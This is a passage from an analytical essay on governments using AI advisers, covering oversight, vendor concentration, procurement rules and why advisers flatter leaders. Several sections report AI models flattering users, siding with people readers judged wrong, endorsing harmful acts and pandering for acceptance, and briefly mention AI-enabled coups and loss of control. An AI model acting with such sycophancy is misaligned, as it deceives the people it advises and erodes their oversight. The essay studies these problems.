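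In July Vasilev told the newspaper 24 Chasa that Robert was still the only confirmed member, though robots called Sofia, Ameca and Ahinora had also said they wanted to join. 24 Chasa's *Иван Василев* reports that he had last talked to a humanoid robot the week before and used other kinds of AI every day. The everyday chatbots probably influence him more than the council does, and they have no official role.

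The minister also has a separate council of human experts, which first met on 15 October. Its members include technology trade associations, which represent their industry. Their interests can bias their advice but also give them a reason to speak up. At that meeting, according to 24 Chasa's *МИДТ*, business representatives complained that companies and researchers couldn't find out which laboratories and computers the publicly funded Sofia Tech Park has, how it chooses who may use them, or what it charges. Vasilev promised a full review within six months. The public therefore knows what these advisers asked and what the minister answered, but nothing comparable seems to exist for Robert.

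The ministry is creating a national programme for AI in public administration, according to Fakti.bg's *Minister Vasilev*. The programme would be a sensible place to decide whether anyone keeps a record of the advice.

### Leaders who ask a chatbot

A leader doesn't need a scheme to get AI advice. In 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said that he used ChatGPT for a second opinion on policy. Tavares (2025), in *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*, objected that general-purpose chatbots sound confident even when they are completely wrong, and that they don't verify what they write. He also worried that sensitive discussions would end up on foreign companies' servers. He proposes publicly governed systems that draw on verified data and leave an audit trail. Tavares runs a company that uses AI to analyse policy, so he stands to gain from his proposal, but his objections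 are reasonable.

Still, Kristersson's habit has some merit. A prime minister has plenty of civil servants to give a first opinion, and nobody expects a leader to explain each time he rejects the view of a friend or newspaper columnist. If leaders had to file a report whenever they rejected a chatbot's suggestion, many would stop asking, or stop mentioning that they had asked. The comparison with a friend fails when many governments ask the same few chatbots, because a mistake like the tariff formula can turn up in several capitals at once.

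Private use also fits the way some policy gets made. Gilbert writes that, more than once, four men from the same school produced a policy overnight in a Downing Street room, over pizza and a beer or two, for announcement in the morning. Any of them could now consult a chatbot on his phone. It might point out a flaw they had all missed, and they could carry on anyway without anyone outside finding out.

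### Overrides that nobody can see

The main weakness of advice that officials may ignore in silence is that the public usually can't tell how they used it. Suppose the minister refuses to fund the flood barrier, the town floods four years later, and a journalist wants to know whether the refusal was reasonable. The AI adviser may have recommended refusing, or it may have recommended building and the minister overrode it. The minister may also have kept rewording the question until the answer changed, or may never have asked. Each possibility would lead to a very different judgement of the minister. The public knows that Kristersson consulted ChatGPT because he mentioned it. Otherwise, people depend on leaks or on disclosure laws that sometimes cover a minister's chatbot records.

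The Emirati government's announcements illustrate the problem. WAM's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026) covers a meeting on 27 November at which ministers considered topics including education, energy, cybersecurity and public finances. It doesn't mention any AI recommendation, though the Cabinet launched the advisers partly for this council. Readers can't tell whether ministers accepted all of the advice, rejected some of it or received none.

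A defender of optional advice could reply that cabinets everywhere keep most of their advice private, and that voters can judge a flood barrier on its merits without knowing what an adviser thought of it. That is a fair point about most decisions. But people outside government do sometimes learn that ministers ignored human advice, because human advisers can speak out. Probation staff objected to the 2014 reform, and in 2016 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned that the payment model could not work. Officials can also resign in protest, or tell an inquiry years later what they recommended. An AI adviser won't resign, and an inquiry can find out what it recommended only if somebody kept a copy.

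## The case against giving AI advice official standing

An AI adviser has official standing if a government endorses it as a source of advice, whether or not ministers have to consult it. Some critics think no AI system should have that status. Ministers could still consult a chatbot informally, but no ministry would issue its answers as recommendations and nobody would have to respond to them.

Few people defend this position in full. The best arguments for it come from critics whose own proposals accept some official use of AI. Some of these arguments count against any official AI adviser, and others only against a duty to consult one.

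### Recommendations that hide a political choice

When the adviser compares the flood barrier's £200 million cost with £150 million of expected damage, it counts £1 of damage in this town the same as £1 of damage anywhere else. Suppose the town is poor, and the minister thinks losing £1 hurts its residents 1.5 times as much as it would hurt the average person. With that weight, the damage counts as £225 million and the barrier is worth building. Any weight above about 1.33 would reverse the recommendation. No engineer can say what the weight should be, but the adviser's recommendation would still read "do not fund", and residents would hear that the computer had decided against them.

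Caputo objects that choices like the weight are legitimate only with democratic approval, which a technical system can't supply however capable it is. Even a perfect estimate of the flood risk would leave the weight undecided. Caputo also describes a more cynical possibility, in which officials blame the system for their own unpopular choices or call the results system errors. This works better the harder the system is to understand. Daniel Sejerøe Hausenkamph, an anti-corruption adviser writing about Albania's AI procurement minister in U4's *Government by AI* (2025), similarly worries that an official could pass off favouritism as a rational calculation that nobody can argue with.

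Human advisers do this too. Caputo notes that scholars have accused scientific advisers of the same laundering, and an economist who writes "poor value for money" on a briefing has also chosen a weight, usually without mentioning it. The minister may never learn what it was, and the town won't. If the ministry published the AI adviser's recommendation and let people question the system, a residents' group could ask for the same calculation with a weight of 1.5 and see how the answer changes. Caputo proposes a similar system for members of Congress, which would show them that a conclusion depends on a particular discount rate and value for preventing one death, and how it changes under other assumptions. Agencies would also have to record how they chose those numbers.

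An official recommendation can be easier to contest than private counsel, but only if the public can see it. The Emirati cabinet's advisers work in confidence, so the public has nothing to contest. Publication isn't enough either, because the agency controls the system that generates the explanations. Caputo concedes that an agency could design the system to emphasize benefits and describe the alternatives unfairly, and suggests a legal duty to present credible alternatives with their strongest arguments, plus an outside body to check samples of the output.

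The legitimacy argument counts against every official adviser that recommends an answer to a question of value, even one that ministers may ignore, but not against an adviser that only sets out the trade-offs. It is a particular problem for a rule that makes ministers explain overrides. A minister who preferred a weight of 1.5 would have to justify it in writing, but could accept the adviser's hidden weight of 1 without explanation. The adviser's value judgement would become the default, and departing from it would look like the political choice. A drafter could fix this by requiring reasons in both cases, at least where the recommendation depends on a value judgement. None of the existing rules described so far seems to do that.

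### A person in charge of a weak tool

Governments usually reassure people about AI by promising that a human will make the final decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021), a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking the policies assign to them. The policies also do harm by making it respectable to adopt flawed tools. When a tool hurts somebody, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

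Human checks on AI advice can fail in casework. Suppose a ministry gives two officials four weeks to review an AI's recommendations on 8,000 flood repair grants. They have about 320 working hours between them, or 2.4 minutes for each application. They would approve nearly everything, and the ministry could still accurately say that a person reviewed every case. More time wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and a colleague gave people pretrial case files, some with an algorithmic risk score. In some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions, because people anchored on the number.

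Adding a human reviewer to an automated decision can also reduce people's legal protection. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that some rights in EU data protection law apply only when a decision rests solely on automated processing. Britain's data protection regulator insists that the human input must be meaningful, but Wilson and colleagues complain that agencies and suppliers rarely explain how they will achieve that.

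Later work has mostly supported Green's diagnosis. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI working together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks. They occurred when the AI was better than the person, and when it wasn't, the combination did better. This undermines the idea that adding a person makes a tool safe, and suggests the problem could get worse as AI advisers improve. But the review compared each pair with its stronger member, so it doesn't show that officials decide worse with AI advice than without it.

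The replies to Green try to make oversight effective, but they concede a lot. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for doing so, accepts that merely having an overseer can create an illusion of control. It calls for ways to test whether oversight works but admits that regulators' criteria are hard to turn into a test. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) gives a more usable list of what a reviewer needs: expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from the organisation. It calls review without them "fictional human oversight". The officials with 2.4 minutes per grant clearly lack time, and a junior one who would annoy a manager by holding up payments probably lacks protection too. A minister has plenty of authority but may lack both the time and the expertise to find the error in a flood model.

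Language models also make oversight harder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the usual approaches to oversight assume a person receives the output of a classifier, a system that sorts cases into categories. A classifier might give a risk score of 70% with no supporting argument. An AI adviser built on a language model also produces an argument for its recommendation, often a fluent one, so the reviewer has to resist the argument as well as the recommendation.

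Green's argument applies only partly to ministers, because it is mainly about tools whose errors somebody is supposed to catch. Ministers are put in charge of things like flood barriers because voters can remove them, and that reason holds even if they are bad at spotting software errors. But governments also use the minister's presence to reassure people about the software, as Ukraine's digital ministry does while its software is still unreliable. That may be sensible during a trial, but it would be a poor reason to extend the software to every cabinet decision before it makes fewer errors.

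The false-assurance argument applies to all official use of AI advice. It may well be strongest against optional advice, because optional systems are usually defended on the grounds that officials can always ignore them. Requiring officials to explain overrides at least produces some evidence of whether they are exercising judgement, although it also puts pressure on them to agree with the AI.

Instead of a ban, Green proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval. A ministry could probably gather that evidence for flood repair grants, but it would struggle to do so for one-off decisions like the barrier. Taken literally, Green's test might therefore allow official AI advisers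 in casework but not in high policy, where most proposals for a consultation duty would place them.

### Many officials asking the same few systems

AlgorithmWatch worries more about officials letting a chatbot frame the question than about them letting it make the decision. An official can check every fact in a chatbot's summary and still miss what it dismissed or presented as a consensus. If a whole department asks similar questions in similar words, the answers will be similar, and apparent agreement among colleagues may be one chatbot's answer repeated. Senior officials then pass the result to the minister, possibly without anyone asking why it put some principles above others.

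Few companies supply these systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, and warns that a failure in one service could spread to many customers at once. Governments have also been coming to rely on a few suppliers. AlgorithmWatch describes Redbox, a chatbot that the British government built for officials using commercial models. It had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, but by October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot Chat had become freely available to many departments.

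Suppose five coastal councils each rely on an adviser that badly underestimates the flood risk one time in ten. If the five advisers err independently, the chance that all five councils get it wrong is 1 in 100,000. If the councils share one adviser that makes the same mistake for everyone, the chance is 1 in 10. The average number of mistaken councils is 0.5 either way. But with a shared adviser the mistakes happen together, and no council gets a different answer that might prompt the others to check. Researchers call this monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) traces the formal version to a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan.

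Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which concludes that the common objections fail and that the remaining ones have some force without being decisive. Hedden and Raghavan doubt, for example, that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that the same people lose out everywhere. Their cases are hiring, lending and criminal justice, where one decision-maker's error rarely depends on whether another would have noticed it. Caputo points out that a shared system also has an advantage in such cases, because if a court orders an agency to correct one algorithm, the correction reaches every case, whereas overturning one caseworker's decision does little to improve the next. These replies are good for flood repair grants but weaker for national policy, where a government depends on somebody disagreeing before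 it commits the money.

Using several competing systems could partly remedy this. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers. If two advisers disagreed about the barrier, the minister would at least have a reason to go back to the flood data. The advisers wouldn't be fully independent, as the shared tariff formula showed. A minister might also quote whichever answer was more convenient, so the ministry would have to keep a record of both.

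The influence argument is strongest against a duty to consult one named system, because the law would require every official to use the same source. It also applies to optional use if the government approves only one supplier. It is a weak argument for keeping AI advice unofficial, because unofficial use is concentrated in the same few products and is much harder to see. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one to two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information rules, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. The British government released seven of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT questions from his time as technology secretary, then rejected requests for broader lists as "vexatious".

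AlgorithmWatch accepts that opaque influence on governments is much older than AI, and it doesn't ask officials to stop using chatbots. But it points out that a reviewer can't detect convergence from a single document, so someone has to compare use across many officials. That requires records, and it is hard to see who would keep them if AI advice were not officially recognized.

In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the researcher Nathan Sanders say the results depend on the application, the model and the people using it, and that AI increases the power of whoever holds it. They are open to independent judges choosing their own AI tools, but they worry about a big technology company running one dominant product throughout the courts. Similarly, they think representatives who use AI to work out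 their own positions in detail gain power, while those who use it to write down what party leaders want give power away. On this view, a government could reasonably offer ministers a choice of approved AI advisers, but not make a single one compulsory, especially if the prime minister's office controlled its instructions.

### Fewer people who could refuse

AI advice also threatens the unintended check that rulers face because they need other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how a government depends on its police, soldiers and intelligence officers, and so can't do too much harm to the population they come from. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about dictators, and argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let leaders replace these people with systems loyal only to the leaders themselves.

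Even an AI that only gives advice can replace the people who would otherwise learn of a plan early. Suppose a minister wants to refuse a town a flood barrier because it voted for the opposition, and needs a respectable justification. Today the minister has to ask an analyst, who might refuse, resign or tell a journalist. A capable AI adviser could write the justification in a minute, and nobody outside the minister's office would see it until it was finished.

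Developers could build some resistance into AI advisers. Forethought's summary of *AI-enabled coups* recommends rules that AI systems follow the law and refuse to assist with coups. These rules might stop an adviser from planning an unlawful order, but they probably wouldn't stop it from writing a biased briefing about a flood barrier. An AI's refusal also has much less force than an official's resignation, because a leader who dislikes one model can quietly try another.

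Officials were never as strong a check on leaders as this argument suggests. Most carry out policies they dislike, and British probation staff objected to a reform in 2014 but did not stop it. AI also helps the people who oversee leaders. Caputo wants congressional staff to be able to ask plain-language questions about a regulation's whole record, which would let them challenge an agency without relying on its experts. Whether AI helps leaders or their overseers more is uncertain and probably depends on how many independent overseers a country already has.

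The worry looks most immediate where a government is already cutting staff. In the United States, Caputo notes, the administration has been cutting jobs and reclassifying career officials so that it can remove them at will, while agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. In June 2026 the Supreme Court also ended the ninety-year-old doctrine that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. These changes have political causes apart from AI, but a president who dismisses analysts loses less if software can do a passable version of their work.

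Denying AI advice official standing would do little about this, because a leader who wants to avoid awkward colleagues can consult a chatbot privately. It matters more whether human advisers keep their place. A consultation duty that adds an AI adviser to the existing staff keeps everyone who could object, while one that replaces a body such as Northern Ireland's climate committee with an AI adviser removes those people by law.

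## Why advisers flatter leaders and whether AI has the same reasons

One of the main reasons for wanting an AI adviser is to avoid the yes-man effect, the tendency of people who depend on a leader to support what the leader already wants. Bulgaria's innovation ministry was counting on this when it claimed that its council of robots had no reason to keep quiet. Whether AI can avoid the effect depends on why human advisers flatter leaders. Economists and game theorists have found two explanations that don't require the advisers to be vain or cowardly.

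### Reporting what the boss already thinks

In Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), a firm wants a worker to investigate a question but can't easily check the worker's effort or answer. It relies on a supervisor's judgement, so the worker does better when the answer matches the supervisor's opinion. This rewards effort, because if the supervisor is roughly right, a worker who investigates carefully will usually reach a similar answer. But a worker who can guess the supervisor's opinion will also shift the answer towards it.

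Suppose an analyst estimates the yearly chance of a severe flood at 2%, which would make a £200 million barrier worth building. The analyst has heard the minister call the flood risk exaggerated, so the analyst reports 1.2%, which is too low to justify building it. The minister takes this as an independent estimate, although it partly reflects the minister's own opinion.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honest reports. Workers' wish to conform also tends to centralise decisions, presumably because there is little point in delegating to people who repeat what the boss thinks. In reply, Ewerhart and Schmitz show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can get both effort and truthful reports from the worker.

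Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objected that the real problem with yes men is in government. A firm run on flattery loses money and tends to go bankrupt, while a government has no such automatic check. Elections are a partial check, but voters judge a whole government every few years, so one slanted flood report is unlikely to decide an election.

Prendergast's trade-off between motivating advisers and getting honest advice should matter less for an AI adviser. A language model doesn't need a bonus to read the tide records, so a ministry loses very little if it stops judging the adviser against the minister's opinion.

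### Backing a plan that usually works

The game theorists Robert Axelrod and Scott Page describe a different incentive in *Rational sycophants and catastrophic risks* (2026). A rational sycophant is an adviser who supports an action despite expecting it to do harm, because the action will probably look like a success. According to Axelrod and Page, this incentive arises when most of an action's possible outcomes are good (a positive median) but the rare bad ones are so bad that its expected value is negative.

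Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 20. Its median outcome is +1, but its expected value is −1.1 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20), so the leader should reject it. Suppose also that the adviser gains 1 if the advice looks right afterwards and loses 1 if it looks wrong. If the leader will go ahead regardless, backing the plan is worth +0.8 to the adviser (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1) and opposing it is worth −0.8, because the plan goes well nine times out of ten. If the leader would listen to an objection and drop the plan, nobody would learn what would have happened, and the adviser would probably get no credit, which is still worse than +0.8.

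The adviser has an incentive to back the plan even though the reward for supporting a success is the same size as the penalty for supporting a failure. That incentive would disappear only if the penalty were more than nine times the reward.

Leaders can't easily detect flattery from an adviser's record. Someone who backs five plans like this one has a 59% chance of being right every time. If that happened, a colleague who opposed all five would have been wrong every time, and the leader would listen to them less. Axelrod and Page conclude that a leader may be unable to tell rational sycophancy from wise counsel even after seeing the outcomes, so rational sycophants can gain influence. Advising against a worthwhile flood barrier is similarly safe for the adviser, because the next few years will probably pass without a severe flood.

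The Ford School of Public Policy's *Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (2026) lists some of the historical cases in the study, including the Vietnam War, the Challenger space shuttle disaster and General Motors' decision to keep a flawed ignition switch. Axelrod also thinks that the presidents of Russia and the United States reward advisers who agree with them, and that this probably contributed to unwarranted optimism about attacking Ukraine and Iran. The model shows that supporting such decisions may have been rational for the advisers, but not that they privately expected disaster. Some presumably made the same mistake as the leader.

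### Which of these reasons an AI has

Human advisers have four common reasons to agree with a leader: career, access, fear and shared views. An AI adviser lacks most of these in their human form, but it has substitutes for some of them.

A civil servant who contradicts a minister may miss a promotion. A language model has no salary or rank to protect, but the company that sells it wants the ministry to renew the contract and other ministries to sign one. The company therefore has a similar motive to flatter, and it can act on that motive by changing how it trains the model.

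Advisers also soften bad news because they want the leader to keep inviting them to meetings. Access can have the same effect with AI, even if no model wants to keep it. If ministers keep using the chatbots they enjoy and drop the ones that annoy them, the chatbots in use will be the agreeable ones.

It is harder to judge whether fear gives AI a reason to flatter. An AI model has no job or liberty to lose, but it learned to write from text by people who had both, and it may have picked up their deference. *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) reports that AI agents in simulated conversations were more likely to follow harmful requests when they had lower status in a hierarchy. Following a harmful request is different from flattering a minister, but the result suggests that a model can respond to rank even when it has nothing to fear.

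The last reason is that leaders tend to appoint people who already agree with them. An AI belongs to no party, but its training text and its developers' choices can give it political leanings. A leader who picks the model can pick one whose leanings suit them.

An adviser who shares a leader's aims may still not give candid advice. In Che, Dessein and Kartik's *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), an adviser knows more than the leader about several projects and shares the leader's preferences among them, but ignores the value to the leader of choosing none. Suppose an analyst thinks better drains would protect a town more than a barrier would, but expects the minister to doubt the case for drains and spend the money elsewhere. The analyst recommends the barrier because it is easier to sell, even if both analyst and minister would be better off with drains. In the model, this happens when choosing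 none of the projects is moderately attractive to the leader. An AI adviser could pander in the same way if its developers rewarded it for getting its recommendations accepted.

### Training on approval

Training can reintroduce flattery. Developers often ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict their choices, and then train the main model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, people choose the one that agrees with them 55% of the time. The second model learns to score agreement slightly higher, and the main model can get that extra score every time by always agreeing. A slight preference among the raters can therefore become a strong habit in the model. This is close to Prendergast's problem, since the people who grade the answers already have opinions about the question.

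Researchers disagree about how much users want flattery. Cheng (2026) found that people who discussed real personal conflicts with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and more eager to keep using it. The 1,500 participants in Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) did not prefer a more sycophantic AI across 30 kinds of decision. People may want support in a quarrel, even if they want the right answer when they have a task. A minister defending an unpopular policy is probably more like the person in the quarrel.

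*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* presents an economic model of an AI that partly aims to please its user, and shows why knowing about the flattery isn't enough to correct for it. Suppose a minister would like to hear that floods are unlikely. If the AI always took half a percentage point off the true risk, a minister who knew this could add it back. But the AI in the model also makes its messages less responsive to the facts. If it reports "about 1%" whether the evidence points to 1% or 2%, the minister can't tell which it is.

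When users don't expect an AI to slant its answers towards their views, their political preferences distort their factual beliefs and they become polarised. Two ministers from opposite wings of a party could arrive at a cabinet meeting with different estimates of the flood risk, each thinking the AI had confirmed theirs.

Training officials to be more sceptical would help only partly, because in this model greater sophistication improves how people interpret advice but can make the advice worse. Knowledge of the subject helps more, because better-informed people get more informative and less biased advice. A minister with good civil servants would therefore also get better advice from the AI, which is a reason not to replace the civil servants with AI.

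The distortion does the most damage when people's political preferences and existing beliefs point in different directions. A minister who dislikes the barrier but suspects that the risk is high is harmed more than one who dislikes it and already thinks the risk is low, because good advice might have changed the first minister's mind. These results depend on an assumed objective, and how strongly real models tend to please their users has to be measured.

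### Counting successes

A ministry could turn an AI adviser into a rational sycophant by judging it on how often its recommendations succeed. If the adviser backed 1,000 plans that each had a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 20, about 900 would succeed, but the country would lose about 1,100 overall. A developer who trained the model on its success rate would be teaching it to back such plans.

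Scoring the size of each result would fix this if there were enough decisions. But with only ten plans, there is a 35% chance that none fails, and governments rarely make ten comparable decisions of this importance.

Another option is to ask the adviser for the probability of failure and score the forecast by the squared gap between it and what happened. For the plan above, an honest forecast of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for a forecast of 0%. The honest forecast does better, but by so little that it would take well over a hundred forecasts to tell the honest adviser from the flattering one. Shulman's idea of training on the plentiful questions, such as what happens to individual workers, is a sensible way to get that many.

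Axelrod and Page recommend judging advisers by the depth and coherence of their advice instead of its outcome, though they accept that leaders can hardly help rewarding advice that turns out well. They also want formal procedures that make leaders consider the worst case. An AI adviser could easily describe the worst case every time. Judging depth is harder, because it can bring back Prendergast's problem. Ministers will tend to find reasoning deeper when they agree with its conclusion, so someone else has to grade it.

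*The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) argues that agents who are shielded from large losses have an incentive to hide the risk of rare, extreme events. It adds that when risks are hard to see and the agent knows more than the person relying on them, no method of risk management can replace making the agent share the losses. An AI adviser can't suffer a loss, which raises the question of whether it should advise on rare disasters. But agents hide risks to collect the gains in the meantime, and an AI adviser doesn't collect those either unless its training rewards success. The argument applies better to the vendor, which gains from renewed contracts and usually loses little when a town floods. Making vendors liable for bad advice might help, though they would probably respond by making their advisers too cautious.

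### Choosing the vendor, the instructions and the sources

Even a well-trained AI adviser can end up agreeing with a leader who controls it. The leader may be able to choose its supplier, its standing instructions, and the documents it reads.

Recent United States rules show the power a buyer has over a vendor. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under the truth-seeking principle, models must be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the ideological neutrality principle, they must not favour "ideological dogmas", and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as one. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor didn't comply, the vendor pays the cost of removing the model.

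In December the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to write the principles into their purchasing policies and set up a way for staff to report outputs that violate them. It exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the office's director extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) passed on the requirements in a purchasing letter in May.

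As written, the rules call for truthfulness and honesty about uncertainty, which a candid adviser needs. But the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, objected that agencies would withhold contracts from companies that didn't match the government's own definitions of truth and neutrality. A vendor that wants to keep its contract has to guess what officials will regard as ideological, much as Prendergast's worker guesses what the supervisor thinks.

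The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has since softened the wording. Its contract clause for language models took effect on 19 October 2026. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the clause replaces the earlier framework with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. But FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and can suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem.

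In FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the final version of the clause a significant improvement but warns that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret it broadly. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says she doesn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. An adviser's unrequested remark that a policy will hurt poor towns might count as ideological content or as good advice, and the government receiving it decides which.

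The government has also used its buying power more bluntly. After Anthropic objected to the Pentagon using its Claude models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that on 27 August 2026 a judge in California found the designation was unlawful retaliation for criticism, but noted that the department was free to choose its vendor. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude.

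The dispute was about what the models may do, not what they advise. But a company would also be building in a restriction if it made an adviser that always stated the worst case and didn't let ministers switch this off. Neither ruling stops a department from changing suppliers.

A buyer can change how an AI adviser responds without changing vendors, because many commercial systems accept standing instructions from the customer. The Office of Management and Budget lists customisable instructions among the features that agencies may ask about. The executive order allows partisan judgements in a model's output if the user prompted them or can readily see them. That is reasonable for a speechwriter who wants a partisan draft, but a minister's office could also instruct the adviser to assume that the government's growth forecast is correct, and anyone who saw only the final recommendation wouldn't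 know. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that vendors must disclose changes they made to a model for foreign governments. The rules don't seem to require anyone to tell the public about changes that an American official requested.

Control over sources, such as the approved set used by the Emirati cabinet's advisers, is the least visible kind of control. Sources can also become biased without any official intervening. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* points out that news organisations increasingly block the programs that collect text for AI companies, while some campaign websites stay open and models treat them as neutral data. Developers who want to avoid accusations of bias have also made models reluctant to judge political claims, so the models often repeat them. A governing party could therefore influence its own ministers' adviser by publishing a lot of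 free material.

### Using AI in place of an awkward board

Private access to an AI can weaken the people who check a leader even if the AI doesn't flatter. Ferreira and Li (2026) show this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, using a model of a company whose board both advises the chief executive and can dismiss them.

The chief executive finds a possible deal but may not be able to assess it. The board could help, but asking for help reveals that the chief executive couldn't manage alone. In the version without AI, a chief executive who could assess the first deal has a two-thirds chance of being able to assess the next one, compared with one-third for one who couldn't and one-half for a new hire. A tough board therefore replaces anyone who asks for help, so nobody would want to ask. Shareholders respond by choosing a somewhat friendlier board, which sometimes keeps a chief executive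 it ought to replace.

Suppose the chief executive also has an AI that can solve some of these problems privately and at almost no cost. The board's advice is still better, but asking the AI reveals nothing, so shareholders have to make the board even friendlier to keep the chief executive talking to it. Chief executives become harder to remove, but their pay falls, so they are no better off, and the company is worth less.

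Ferreira and Li get a more favorable result when AI improves the chief executive's own skills, because the company gains. The board still becomes friendlier, however. Giving the board AI as well offsets some of this change, but AI would have to help directors much more than chief executives to reverse it.

Ministers differ from chief executives in that no shareholder decides how tough a cabinet or parliament is, and ministers can lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to competence. But the basic temptation seems realistic. A minister who doesn't understand a flood model can ask a chatbot without embarrassment and without the finance ministry finding out. The result depends on the consultation being private. If every minister had to consult the AI adviser and the ministry kept a record, asking would no longer be a sign of weakness, and others could see the question. This is a good argument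 for requiring consultation, provided that ministers must still consult people too.

### What would keep an AI adviser candid

During training, the people who rate the adviser's answers should be able to check them and shouldn't know what the user hopes to hear. To test for flattery, a ministry can use a method from *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* that varies a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs independently. Testers could ask the adviser the same flood question as four imaginary ministers. Two want the barrier and two don't, and in each pair one believes the risk is high and the other believes it is low. The tide records are the same for all four, so a candid adviser should give them all much the same estimate. The test can work even when nobody will know the true risk for decades.

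The AI adviser should give probabilities and the size of possible losses, and its developers should score it over hundreds of forecasts. For one-off decisions, people outside the ministry should grade its reasoning before anyone knows the outcome.

Someone other than the leader it advises should choose an AI adviser's vendor, write its standing instructions and approve its sources. An audit office that reports to parliament could do this, with contracts that a minister can't cancel after an unwelcome answer. But leaders have rivals who want them to fail, so a prime minister may reasonably distrust an adviser that somebody else set up. Letting the leader's staff inspect and test the system, but not alter it, would partly address that worry.

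Developers and ministries could meet the training and scoring conditions with existing methods. The ownership condition is harder, because the people taking the advice would have to give up control. The American rules let the agencies that use the models choose the vendor, so a legislature would probably have to move that choice elsewhere.

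## How far current AI models give way to the person they advise

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers usually measure it by changing only what a model is told about the person asking, as in the test with four imaginary ministers. By late 2026 they had done this with party labels, nationalities, job skills and deliberately wrong answers. Nobody seems to have published a test with a head of government as the person asking, so conclusions about leaders rest on studies of other people.

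### Siding with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with human judgement. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed what the writer had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. They endorsed 47% of a set of harmful acts that included forging a former supervisor's signature.

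These figures are about personal conduct and describe older models such as GPT-4o. No comparable rates seem to be public for the models released in autumn 2026, so a government buying an adviser now can't assume that it is equally bad or that it is better.

The same team ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering or a critical reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-round chat. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault,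 compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. The replies swayed them just as much whether the tone was warm or neutral, and whether or not they were told that an AI had written them. But people who saw the adviser as more objective were swayed more. A government's official AI adviser will probably look more objective than a chatbot on a phone, and this could make its flattery more persuasive.

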